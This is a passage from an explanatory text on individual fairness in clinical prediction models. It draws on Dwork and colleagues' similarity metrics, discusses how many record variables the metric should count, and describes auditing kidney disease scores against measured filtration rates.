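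Dwork and colleagues discuss adjusting the metric when people have had unequal access to resources. For affirmative action, they suggest treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group. A hospital could likewise compare Black and white patients who visit less often than most patients of their own race. But this relies on the untestable assumption that people would keep their rank if their race were different.

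The number of variables is a problem for individual fairness too. If the metric counts every entry in the record, two patients with the same heart condition may be far apart because of old injuries and unrelated prescriptions, and individual fairness then hardly restricts how differently the hospital treats them. If the metric counts only a few entries, someone has to choose them. Dwork and colleagues also prove that for some metrics, the loss from requiring individual fairness grows at least in proportion to the metric's dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways people can differ. Many entries in a health record overlap, so the metric's dimension may be much lower than the number of variables.

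Individual fairness is most practical for an audit when the hospital can directly measure how similar patients are in the relevant respect. Dwork and colleagues note that an auditor can test a classifier using data the classifier never receives. A hospital could measure the kidney filtration rate of several hundred patients and check whether those with the same rate get similar scores for kidney disease, whatever their race. The audit would not depend on creatinine, earlier diagnoses or a guess about what anyone's record would otherwise have contained. It would treat kidney damage as a good reason for a higher score even if the damage resulted from unequal living conditions, which strict counterfactual fairness would not allow. Schizophrenia has no comparable measurement, because the diagnosis rests on a clinician's judgment of the patient's symptoms.
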